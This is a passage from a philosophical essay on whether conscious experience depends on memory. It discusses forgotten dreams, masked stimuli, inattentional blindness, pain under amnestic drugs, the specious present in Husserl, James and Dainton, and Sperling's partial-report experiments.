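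A defender of the recall claim can use a weaker sense of "could". Uriah Kriegel and Anna Giustina defend the premise that it is conceivable for any conscious state to be remembered later. They apply this even to a person whose brain can store nothing, because her experiences are the same in kind as those other people remember. Cases of sedated patients could not refute this premise. But the premise doesn't make experience depend on memory, since a creature with no memory could satisfy it.

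### Waking sleepers to ask

Most people forget most of their dreams, and a permanently forgotten dream seems to be an ordinary example of an experience that leaves no trace. To learn about dreams before people forget them, researchers wake sleepers many times a night and ask what they experienced just before waking.

In *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) recorded sleepers' brain activity through a net of 256 electrodes and woke them about 1,000 times in total. On waking, the sleepers described a dream, said that nothing had been going through their minds, or were sure they had been dreaming but could not say about what.

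When people reported a dream, a region at the back of the brain had shown fewer of the slow waves typical of deep sleep. This was also true, over a smaller area, when they said they had dreamt but could not recall what the dream was about. When they could recall it, the main difference was more fast activity further forward, in frontal and parietal areas. This is the pattern we would expect if the sleepers had dreamt in both cases but stored the dream in only one. In another experiment, researchers monitored the back region as people slept and predicted with 87% accuracy whether they would report a dream.

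But people who wake with the impression of having dreamt, yet recall no content, may have had a dream with hardly any content to recall. Fazekas, Nemeth and Overgaard (2019) propose in *White dreams are made of colours* that these "white dreams" are faint and sketchy while they last. Someone who wakes from a dream of a vague grey shape may have little to report even though she has forgotten nothing. The evidence from the back of the brain fits this account too.

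Researchers now use the same method under anaesthesia, when a person may be dreaming and unaware of their surroundings. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, reviewed 157 studies with almost 88,000 participants and found that the share of people who recalled a dream varied widely, with higher rates in experiments than elsewhere. Some of that variation may depend on how soon researchers ask. *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia* describes a plan to wake volunteers immediately after playing them sounds, so that the drug has less time to erase their memories.

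### Dreams that nobody dreamt

Waking someone quickly shortens the gap between the dream and the report but doesn't eliminate it. In *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a person could wake with the memory of a dream she never experienced. Her brain might compose the story unconsciously during the night and put it straight into memory.

Dennett was partly trying to explain dreams whose stories seem to lead up to the sound that wakes the dreamer. He once dreamt of a long search for a neighbour's goat, which bleated when he found it, and woke to find that the bleat was the buzz of his alarm clock. It is hard to see how the story could have led up to the buzz if he experienced the search before the alarm went off, but his brain could have fitted the story to the buzz if it assembled the memory as he woke.

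Evidence about timing doesn't settle whether people experience dreams while they are asleep. William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman woke people after either 5 or 15 minutes of rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and asked them which it had been. The sleepers were right 92 times out of 111. This counts against the idea that every dream memory forms at the moment of waking. But a brain that composed a story unconsciously would also produce a longer one in 15 minutes than in 5.

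Behaviour during sleep is better evidence that people experience dreams as they happen. Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming, and some can signal this with eye movements agreed in advance, because the paralysis of REM sleep spares the eyes. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) asked lucid dreamers questions while they slept. One dreamer, asked to subtract six from eight, moved his eyes left and right twice to signal the answer. Out of 158 questions, dreamers answered 29 correctly and 5 wrongly, and gave an unclear answer or none to the rest. It is hard to believe that their brains were only forming memories to be recalled on waking, with no experience during sleep.

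Lucid dreams are unusual, though, and ordinary ones might still work as Dennett suggested. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder lack the normal paralysis of REM sleep and act out their dreams. In *Evidence that non-dreamers do dream* (2015), Herlin and colleagues describe a few patients who had not recalled a dream for at least ten years. On video, they argued, fought and made speeches in their sleep, just like patients who did recall dreams. If they were dreaming, their dreams left no trace. A sceptic can answer that a sleeping brain might run through a quarrel without experiencing it, as Budson and colleagues think a delirious patient might undress without awareness.

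Dennett's proposal also implies that remembering something doesn't prove it was experienced, because a brain could store a memory of a dream that was never experienced. Even if people remembered exactly what they experienced, we would need evidence other than memory to show this.

### Two histories of a vanished disc

In 1992 Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that over short enough intervals, nothing could distinguish a forgotten experience from one that never happened. Their paper *Time and the Observer* discusses a well-known visual effect in which a disc flashes on a screen for about 30 milliseconds, followed by a ring that fits closely around its edge. People who would have seen the disc if it had appeared alone say they saw only the ring.

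Here are two histories that would each produce that report:

- She saw the disc, but the ring wiped out her memory of it before she could speak. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Orwellian", after the officials in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite the records of things that happened.
- The ring stopped the disc from ever reaching consciousness, and she correctly remembers seeing only a ring. They call this "Stalinesque", after Stalin's show trials, in which the authorities staged false events for the public.

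Suppose we ask the subject to press a button as soon as anything appears. Fehrer and Raab found in 1962 that people respond to a masked shape as quickly as to one they can see. The Orwellian says she pressed because she saw the shape and then forgot it. The Stalinesque theorist says the shape triggered the movement unconsciously. She can also guess better than chance whether there was a disc, which might come from a remnant of a forgotten experience or from information that never became conscious. She can't tell which explanation is right, because either way she believes she saw no disc.

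Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that there is no fact about which history is true. In their view, the brain makes many judgements at different times and places, and there is no point that a judgement must pass to become conscious. So it makes no sense to ask whether the ring arrived before or after the disc passed that point.

Critics reply that a question can have an answer even if nobody can find it. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs when he died, though no evidence of the number survives. The analogy is imperfect because we know how the hairs could have been counted, whereas to settle the case of the disc we would need to know which brain event is the experience. A neuroscientist could look for an event that accompanies conscious sight in clearer cases, then check whether it occurs during the 50 milliseconds before the ring takes effect. But she would have picked that event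 because people reported seeing something whenever it occurred, and those reports always came later. If it also occurred when the disc went unreported, she could say either that the person saw the disc and forgot it or that the event isn't enough for sight.

The test can still be useful. If one brain event accounted for reports under masking, distraction, sleep and anaesthesia better than any rival, it would be reasonable to use it to judge disputed cases too. The conclusion would be only as strong as the theory built on those other cases, and theorists don't yet agree on one.

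### Blindness or amnesia?

Failures of attention that last several seconds raise the same question. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a film of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock had earlier named this kind of failure "inattentional blindness".

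In a 1999 chapter titled *Inattentional Amnesia*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe suggested that people who don't report an unexpected object might have seen it and forgotten it. Experimenters usually ask about the object after it has gone. On his view, we see objects all across a scene but can later recall only what we attend to.

Wolfe supported this with experiments in which people searched the same display hundreds of times, looking for one letter after another. They did not get more efficient. Although the letters stayed in view and people had attended to every one, they apparently formed no lasting picture of the display that they could consult. If people remember so little of what they see, it would not be surprising if they remembered nothing of a gorilla they hadn't attended to.

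Wolfe's idea can be tested in a way the story of the disc cannot, because the gorilla stays on the screen for several seconds. Ward and Scholl (2015) told people to press a key immediately if they saw anything new, and many still failed to report an unexpected object while it was in front of them. To keep the amnesia account, Wolfe would have to say that they forgot the object within a fraction of a second, repeatedly, for as long as it was there. That is possible, but it leaves very little difference between seeing without remembering and not seeing.

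Both accounts assume that people who say they didn't notice an object either didn't see it or forgot it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found that such people could still guess its location or colour better than chance. They argue that many had seen the object faintly but were cautious about saying so, which would mean that they had neither missed it nor forgotten it.

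### What behaviour at the time adds

The examples differ most in what the person does during the event.

| Event | At the time | Later | Main rival to "felt and forgotten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc hidden by a ring | Presses a button as fast as for a visible disc | Says she saw only a ring | She responded to the disc unconsciously |
| Unexpected gorilla | Usually nothing | Says she saw no gorilla | She never saw it, or saw it faintly |
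| Dream without content | Lies still, with fewer slow waves at the back of the brain | Says she dreamt but not what | The dream had little content |
| Breathing tube under anaesthesia | Squeezes on command, and twice for pain | Remembers nothing | She obeyed without feeling anything |
| Shock on a sedative | Rates her pain and judges words | Remembers less, or nothing at higher doses | Hard to find one that would not also apply to people who remember |

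If a drug would have erased any memory of pain, a patient's failure to remember pain is only weak evidence that she felt none. As an invented example, suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that an anaesthetised patient feels pain and that she feels nothing. She squeezes twice, which we think is four times as likely if she is in pain, so the probability that she is in pain rises from 50% to 80%. The next day she remembers nothing. If the drug would have erased the memory 99% of the time, the probability falls only to 79.8%, much as forgetting infancy barely changes the odds that infants feel things. What we believe about the patient therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight we give to the squeeze. For the same reason, *General Anesthesia*, a 2019 review, warns that questioning patients after they recover misses many events.

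Sedated volunteers show the same kind of behaviour that convinces us anyone else is in pain. As with H.M., the only special reason to doubt them is that they fail to store the moment, which is a reason only for someone who already accepts the recall claim. Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument doesn't help here either, because it depends on the two histories leading to the same evidence at every moment when anyone could check. They accept that we can tell forgetting from never having known over longer periods, and a sedated person can talk for half an hour.

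Like H.M., the people in these cases still had some short-lived memory. The anaesthetised patient must remember the instruction long enough to obey it, and the volunteer must remember the shock for a few seconds to rate it. At most, these cases show that an experience can leave no *lasting* trace. A missing report can't prove even that, because a patient who recalls nothing may still have changed in ways that affect behaviour, like the boys who reacted more strongly to vaccination months after circumcision.

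### Does forgotten pain matter?

A hospital could offer you two ways of having the same operation. In one, an anaesthetic keeps you from feeling anything. In the other, you are awake and in agony for an hour, and a drug then erases every memory of it. Your body heals equally well either way, and you feel the same the next morning. The strict form of the recall claim implies that an hour you could never remember contains no pain, so the two options don't differ, yet most people would want the anaesthetic.

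In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), Dennett discussed drugs that prevent memory, which he called "amnestics". In the 1940s some doctors operated on patients who had received only curare, a drug that paralyses without relieving pain. The patients lay still during surgery but complained afterwards, and doctors were slow to believe them. In 1947 a volunteer was paralysed while awake and, according to Pandit, felt breathless and choking. The doctors learned of their mistake because their patients could remember. If they had also given an amnestic, the patients would have had no memory of pain to report, and the operations would have seemed as successful as those under a real anaesthetic.

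In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman asked readers to imagine a painful operation during which they would scream and beg the surgeon to stop, followed by a drug that erased the memory. He reported, from informal observation, that most people were surprisingly indifferent to the pain. He felt pity for his suffering self, but no more than he would for a stranger. Even that much pity is a reason to choose an anaesthetic, since few of us would let a stranger scream for an hour to save a little money.

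Their indifference may have more to do with the pain being over than with its being forgotten. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined waking in a hospital where surgeons operate without anaesthetic and then give patients a drug to make them forget. He can't remember whether he has had his operation. A nurse tells him that he either suffered through a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit hoped he had already had the ten-hour operation, although this would mean much more pain in his life.

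You can share his preference without thinking that the ten hours were painless or didn't count. You would be relieved for the same reason even if you remembered all of them. To learn whether forgetting matters, we have to ask about future pain. A person who will be in agony at noon has reason to dread it whether or not she will remember it at one o'clock.

Forgetting removes some of the harm. A patient who remembers lying awake and paralysed on the operating table may have nightmares for years, and Pandit notes that feeling entombed distresses such patients more than the pain does. An amnestic could spare her the nightmares, so it can be worth giving even after an anaesthetic has failed. It would not make the experience itself less painful. When a patient squeezes on command, the anaesthetist's usual response is to deepen the anaesthetic.

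## Does a single moment have to hold some of the past?

Clive Wearing forgot most events within seconds, but he could still follow a tune. By the time the second note of a scale sounds, the first has stopped, so a listener who hears *re* come after *do* must have kept something of *do*. The short-span claim extends this point from tunes to all experience, so even a moment spent looking at an unchanging blue sky would hold some of what has just passed.

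Seeing movement also seems to need the recent past. You can see a clock's smoothly sweeping second hand move, but with the hour hand you can only see that it *has* moved. Phillips takes this contrast from C. D. Broad and uses it against Thomas Reid's theory that people perceive movement by seeing where a thing is now and remembering where it was. Someone who looks at the hour hand after lunch and remembers its position at noon does both, but still doesn't see it move.

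Part of the difference is how far each hand travels in a short time. In half a second, the tip of a second hand ten centimetres long moves about five millimetres. The tip of an hour hand of the same length moves less than a hundredth of a millimetre. If we see about half a second at a time, we can see the second hand move but not the hour hand, even if we remember where the hour hand was at noon.

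### The specious present

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), used E. R. Clay's term "specious present" for the short span we experience as now. He thought nobody experiences the strict present, which is a point with no length. The present we do experience is, he wrote, "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back", wide enough to sit on and look both ways in time. On his account, we feel a short interval as a whole and only afterwards pick out its beginning and end.

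James contrasted this with an imaginary consciousness like a "glow-worm spark", which lights up only the point it covers. A creature with such a consciousness might still talk sensibly if its brain produced the words in the right order, but it would be aware only of the word it was saying. So even fluent speech, like that of the amnesic patients who keep feeling they have just woken, doesn't prove that a speaker is still aware of the start of her sentence when she reaches the end.

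He also distinguished the specious present from recall. He wrote that a creature that could never recall anything might still sense time passing, but only over the last few seconds.

James put the core of the specious present at up to a dozen seconds, based on an experiment in which people could tell one series of forty clicks from another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, however, such experiments measured how accurately people could recall a series after hearing it. You can check the figure by clapping three times, a second apart. When the third clap sounds, you know there was a first one, but you probably don't still hear it. Philosophers' estimates now run from about 0.3 seconds (Galen Strawson) to 1.5 seconds (Michael Lockwood). The psychologist Ernst Pöppel's figure of two to three seconds comes partly from how people group the ticks of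 a metronome. That grouping may show how the brain organises information but not how much change anyone experiences at once.

### How a moment could contain a melody

In 1875 the psychologist Wilhelm Volkmann argued that to think of two things as one after the other, "we must think them both at once". On *retentional* models, a momentary or very brief experience therefore presents a longer stretch of time.

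Edmund Husserl's account is the best known. He used the word "retention" for how a just-past note stays in present experience. A retention presents a loud violin note as just past, whereas the string's fading reverberation is a faint sound that the listener hears *now*. Like James's primary memory, retention also differs from recollection, because the note has not left consciousness. Husserl compared it to a comet's tail. If *do*, *re* and *mi* follow one another quickly, then as *mi* begins, the listener hears *mi*, retains *re* as just past and retains *do* as slightly further past, all in the same instant. She also has a "protention", an openness to what comes next, which may be quite specific if she knows the tune.

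William Stern rejected Volkmann's requirement in 1897 and called it a dogma. On *extensional* models, which develop his idea, an experience of change takes time, as the change does. Hearing *do* and then *re* is one experience with an earlier and a later part, and the listener experiences the parts together although they don't happen at the same time. Barry Dainton, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), defends a model of this kind.

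Extensional models have to explain how these longer experiences join up. If each covers two notes, hearing a scale seems to require one experience of *do*–*re* and another of *re*–*mi*, so the listener would hear *re* twice. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1915 that the two experiences overlap and share a single hearing of *re*. The listener experiences *do* together with *re*, and *re* together with *mi*, but by the time she hears *mi* she can only remember *do*.

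A third kind of model does without the specious present. Philippe Chuard thinks experience is a series of very brief stills, which seems to flow because the stills change gradually and people remember earlier ones. Dainton objects by imagining five people in a line beside a tennis match who open their eyes for an instant, one after another. Together they have five successive glimpses, but none of them sees the ball move. Chuard can reply that the case is different for one person who has all five glimpses and remembers them.

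### Which models make memory part of experience?

In Husserl's model, memory is part of experience because each moment includes its retentions. Geoffrey Lee agrees that a very brief state can represent *do* followed by *re*, but he denies that the state retains anything. The state might represent events that no earlier experience included, and it need not represent *do* as past, only as earlier than *re*.

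Dainton's model doesn't seem to need memory within the span either, because the hearing of *do* is itself part of the experience. Phillips argues that memory is still involved. He thinks all kinds of memory are united by preserving a past psychological success, such as having heard *do*. On an extensional model, the present phase of an experience depends on the phases before it, and Phillips thinks this dependence is arguably enough to count as memory.

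But Dainton's relation of being experienced together goes both ways. If *do* is experienced with *re*, then *re* is experienced with *do*. Memory goes only one way, since hearing *re* can preserve the hearing of *do*, but hearing *do* can't preserve a hearing of *re* that hasn't happened yet. Phillips could say that the later phase also depends on the earlier one in a way that the earlier one doesn't depend on the later. That dependence would then be the memory, and Dainton would have to add it to his model.

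Some experiences of motion may not need any record of earlier positions. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the bank beside it, part of the bank seems to drift upwards without getting any higher. Robin Le Poidevin suggests that one mechanism in the brain registers motion and another, which relies on short-term memory, tracks changes in position. If the first can work alone, a moment of experience might include an impression of movement without any record of where things were. Critics answer that the bank can seem to stay in place only if it also seems to last for a while.

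### An unchanging blue

The argument from melodies and clock hands applies only to experiences of change. The models differ about a viewer who sees only an even, unchanging blue.

| Model | Is memory part of hearing *re* after *do*? | What the unchanging blue involves |
|---|---|---|
| Husserl's retentional model | Yes, as a retention of *do* | Blue now, with a tail of blue just past |
| Lee's brief states | No | A state that represents blue, and need not represent anything earlier |
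| Dainton's extensional model | No, though Phillips thinks it is | A stretch of blue whose successive parts the viewer experiences together |
| Chuard's stills | Memory accompanies the stills but is not part of them | A still image, complete in itself |

Lee doesn't discuss the blue in these terms, but his account doesn't seem to require that a state representing blue also represent an earlier blue.

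Husserl held that even the perception of an unchanging object has "the character of change". Brian O'Shaughnessy takes a similar view because he thinks experience is a process, so a new part of it is always taking place even when its type and content stay the same. This is a plausible description of experience, but it doesn't follow that the viewer is aware of the renewal. A candle flame constantly renews itself, yet it can look steady in still air. O'Shaughnessy's observation also doesn't show that an ongoing experience holds its own recent past, as the short-span claim requires.

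Introspection can't settle the matter, because nobody experiences only blue. James noted that a person who shuts her eyes and tries to attend only to time still experiences her heartbeat, her breathing and scraps of words. He added that even when a sensation stays the same, fading traces of its earlier moments may accompany the present one.

In 1983, Josef Zihl and colleagues described a patient who could hardly see movement after damage to both sides of her brain. Tea pouring from a pot looked frozen to her, but she still saw the tea. This counts against the idea that seeing must include seeing change, although she could still perceive change in other ways, such as hearing speech and feeling her own body move.

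### Twelve characters in a twentieth of a second

Laboratory researchers study a related question about how much of the last half-second people experience. Observers who glimpse a card full of letters often insist they saw more than they can report. Sperling (1960) remarked in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* that the question "What did you see?" asks a person to report "both what he remembers and what he has forgotten".

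Sperling trained five people to write down everything they could from a card shown for 50 milliseconds. They got about 4.3 characters right on average, with individual averages from 3.8 to 5.2. The number hardly depended on how many characters the card held, as long as it held more than the person's limit. People did no better when they saw the card for half a second than when they saw it for 15 milliseconds, so the limit didn't come from too short a look.

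The largest cards had twelve characters in three rows, with two letters and two numbers in each row. Straight after the card vanished, a high, middle or low tone told people which row to report. They got about three of its four characters right. If only 4.3 characters had been available, spread evenly over the card, people would have got about 1.4 in a row. Since the tone could pick any row, about nine of the twelve must have been available.

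Sperling then delayed the tone by up to a second. After about half a second, according to Hanover College, the number available had fallen to roughly what people could report without a tone.

### In detail or in outline

Ned Block concludes that people experience more than working memory can hold. Sperling's subjects said they saw all the characters, and the results show that the brain briefly had detailed information about most of them. Block thinks the simplest explanation is that the subjects experienced the specific shapes of nearly all twelve, and that the limit of about four applies only to what they could retain and report.

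A 2003 experiment by Rogier Landman and colleagues gives him further support. People saw eight rectangles, then a blank screen, then the rectangles again, and had to say whether one of them had turned. Without a cue, they could keep track of about four. When a cue during the blank pointed to the rectangle that might have turned, they could keep track of nearly all eight, even if the cue came a second and a half after the first display.

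Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher replied in 2016 that people see a few things in detail and the rest only as a summary of colours, textures and rough shapes. On this view, Sperling's subjects were right that they saw a whole grid of characters, but they didn't see every one as a specific letter or digit.

A variation on Sperling's experiment supports this reply. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues mixed letter-like shapes with real letters in rows that people didn't have to report. People still felt that they had seen only letters. In a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people looked around scenes in a virtual-reality headset while the computer removed the colour from everything far from where they were looking. Almost a third failed to notice, even when less than 5% of the display was in colour. People who don't notice that most of a scene has turned grey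 are unreliable judges of how richly they saw it.

Block can answer that people may see a false letter's shape without noticing that the letter is false. A proofreader may look straight at a misprint, see every stroke and take it for the right letter. But this answer makes people's impressions weaker evidence for his view, and his argument began with their impression that they saw all the letters.

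The gap between seeing and remembering may also vary from person to person. Gottlieb (2018), in *Consciousness and the limits of memory*, argues that people with exceptional memory for their own lives and savants with extraordinary visual memory might be able to hold in memory everything an earlier perception contained. If so, Block's conclusion wouldn't apply to everyone, though it could still apply to Sperling's subjects.

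### A cue after the stimulus has gone

The dispute assumes that what Sperling's subjects experienced was fixed before the tone sounded. Claire Sergent and colleagues tested a similar assumption in 2013. They briefly showed people a patch of stripes on the left or right of a screen, so faint that it was sometimes invisible. A cue then drew attention to one side. When that was the side where the patch had been, people judged the stripes' tilt more accurately and rated the patch as more visible. The effect occurred even when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch had disappeared.

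Sergent and colleagues concluded that attention can make someone consciously see a stimulus that has already gone. If the same thing happens with letters, a tone could make people consciously see the detail in the row it indicates, and we wouldn't need to suppose that they had seen all three rows in detail beforehand. Phillips made a similar point about Sperling's experiment in a 2011 paper.

The comparison isn't exact, because Sergent's patch was at the edge of visibility and Sperling's characters were easy to see. The cue might also have strengthened a person's memory of a faint experience that she would otherwise have lost. Dennett and Kinsbourne raised the same kind of uncertainty about the masked disc. Block favours a similar interpretation of an everyday case, in which someone reading notices a clock only after it has stopped striking but can still count the strokes. In his view, she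 experienced the strokes as they sounded and could think about them only later. Budson and colleagues disagree, because they hold that she becomes conscious of the strokes only by remembering them.

If Sergent and colleagues are right, this is one of the clearest cases of an experience that needs memory, because nobody could see the patch 400 milliseconds late unless the brain had kept a trace of it. But the trace would be a cause of the experience, and the experience itself need not include anything earlier than the patch.

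### Experience as entry into working memory

Some scientists think experiencing something is the same as holding it in working memory, or something close to that. Kouider interprets the late brain wave he found in infants this way. Dehaene's theory is similar, because when the brain broadcasts a sight to many systems at once, it also holds that sight ready for use.

These theories imply a form of the short-span claim. Working memory keeps information over time, so a person who experiences a flash must retain it for at least a moment. The brain wave that Dehaene treats as a sign of conscious sight comes about 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, so if the flash lasts a tenth of a second, she experiences it after it has ended.

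But this requirement is weaker than Husserl's. If a red light flashes in a dark room, Husserl's view implies that the first instant of red comes with a retention of the darkness. Working-memory theories require the viewer to keep only the red.

Jesse Prinz defends a still weaker version, arguing that we experience what attention makes available to working memory, even if it never gets in. He can therefore accept that people experienced more of Sperling's characters than they could store, if they were attending to the whole card. His theory requires that a person could hold what she experiences in memory for a few seconds, so it is more like a short-term version of the recall claim.

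Studies of unconscious working memory also challenge these theories. In 2011 David Soto and colleagues showed people a striped patch, masked so well that they often reported seeing nothing. After a delay, people judged whether a second patch tilted to the left or right of the first, and did better than chance even when they reported not seeing the first. Trübutschek and colleagues later found much the same for the position of an unseen target. People may have guessed at once and then consciously remembered the guess, though Trübutschek's brain recordings suggest otherwise.

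If people can hold something in working memory without experiencing it, then being in working memory isn't sufficient for experience, though it might still be necessary. Block's argument challenges the claim that it is necessary, since it implies that people experience things that never enter working memory. A theorist who equates experience with working memory has to answer both challenges, but someone who makes only the short-span claim can ignore unconscious working memory, because that claim doesn't imply that holding the past is sufficient for experience.

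Block's conclusion is also compatible with the short-span claim. Even if people experience all twelve characters, they may do so through the brief store that Sperling measured, which is a kind of memory.

### How brief could an experience be?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, estimates of the shortest possible perceptual experience range from 25 to 240 milliseconds, depending on the stimulus and the task. A one-millisecond flash of light can look as though it lasts between 100 and 400 milliseconds, so the brain goes on responding after the flash has ended. Finley would count this continued response as memory, but only because he defines memory so broadly.

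An experience that takes time doesn't necessarily hold any of its own past. Suppose someone experiences a uniform blue for 50 milliseconds. If the blue in the last 10 milliseconds is exactly as it would have been without the first 40, the experience lasts 50 milliseconds but retains none of its past. Integrated information theory, as Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch presented it in 2015, seems to allow something like this. They suggested that each experience covers about a hundred milliseconds, and that the apparent stream of experience is a series of separate "snapshots".

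An experience with no duration at all is a stranger idea. Whether it makes sense depends on whether experience is more like a thrown ball being at its highest point, which happens at a single instant, or more like running, which takes time. A runner can be running at noon because she is also running before and after it. The philosopher Matthew Soteriou thinks experience is like running, so that what a person experiences at an instant depends on what she experiences over a stretch of time that includes it.

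Even if the idea is coherent, it probably doesn't describe any animal. Neurons communicate by changing their voltage and releasing chemicals, and both take time. At a single instant a brain has a pattern of charges and chemicals but no signal travelling anywhere. Lee thinks experiences last exactly as long as the brain processes behind them, and concludes that they are brief but never instantaneous.

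### The first moment after a dreamless sleep

An isolated experience may be less strange than one with no duration. Suppose a loud bang wakes a woman from a dreamless sleep. When the bang begins, she has no just-past experience to retain, yet it startles her and she seems to hear it from the start.

Husserl can hold that every conscious moment retains an earlier one, because experience can have a beginning without having a first instant. Suppose a listener is unconscious up to and including three o'clock, and conscious at every instant afterwards. Ten milliseconds after three, she can retain what she heard five milliseconds earlier. The same holds however close to three we look, because there is always another instant in between. So at every instant when she hears anything, she has already heard something.

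This works only if experience can be divided without limit. If the shortest possible experience lasts 25 milliseconds, the first one of the morning has no earlier experience to hold, so Husserl would have to say that its later part holds its earlier part. That is plausible if someone wakes to a bang, which swells and fades and would sound different if they lost track of how it began. If they wake to an unchanging blue light instead, it is hard to see what the later part would gain by holding the earlier part.
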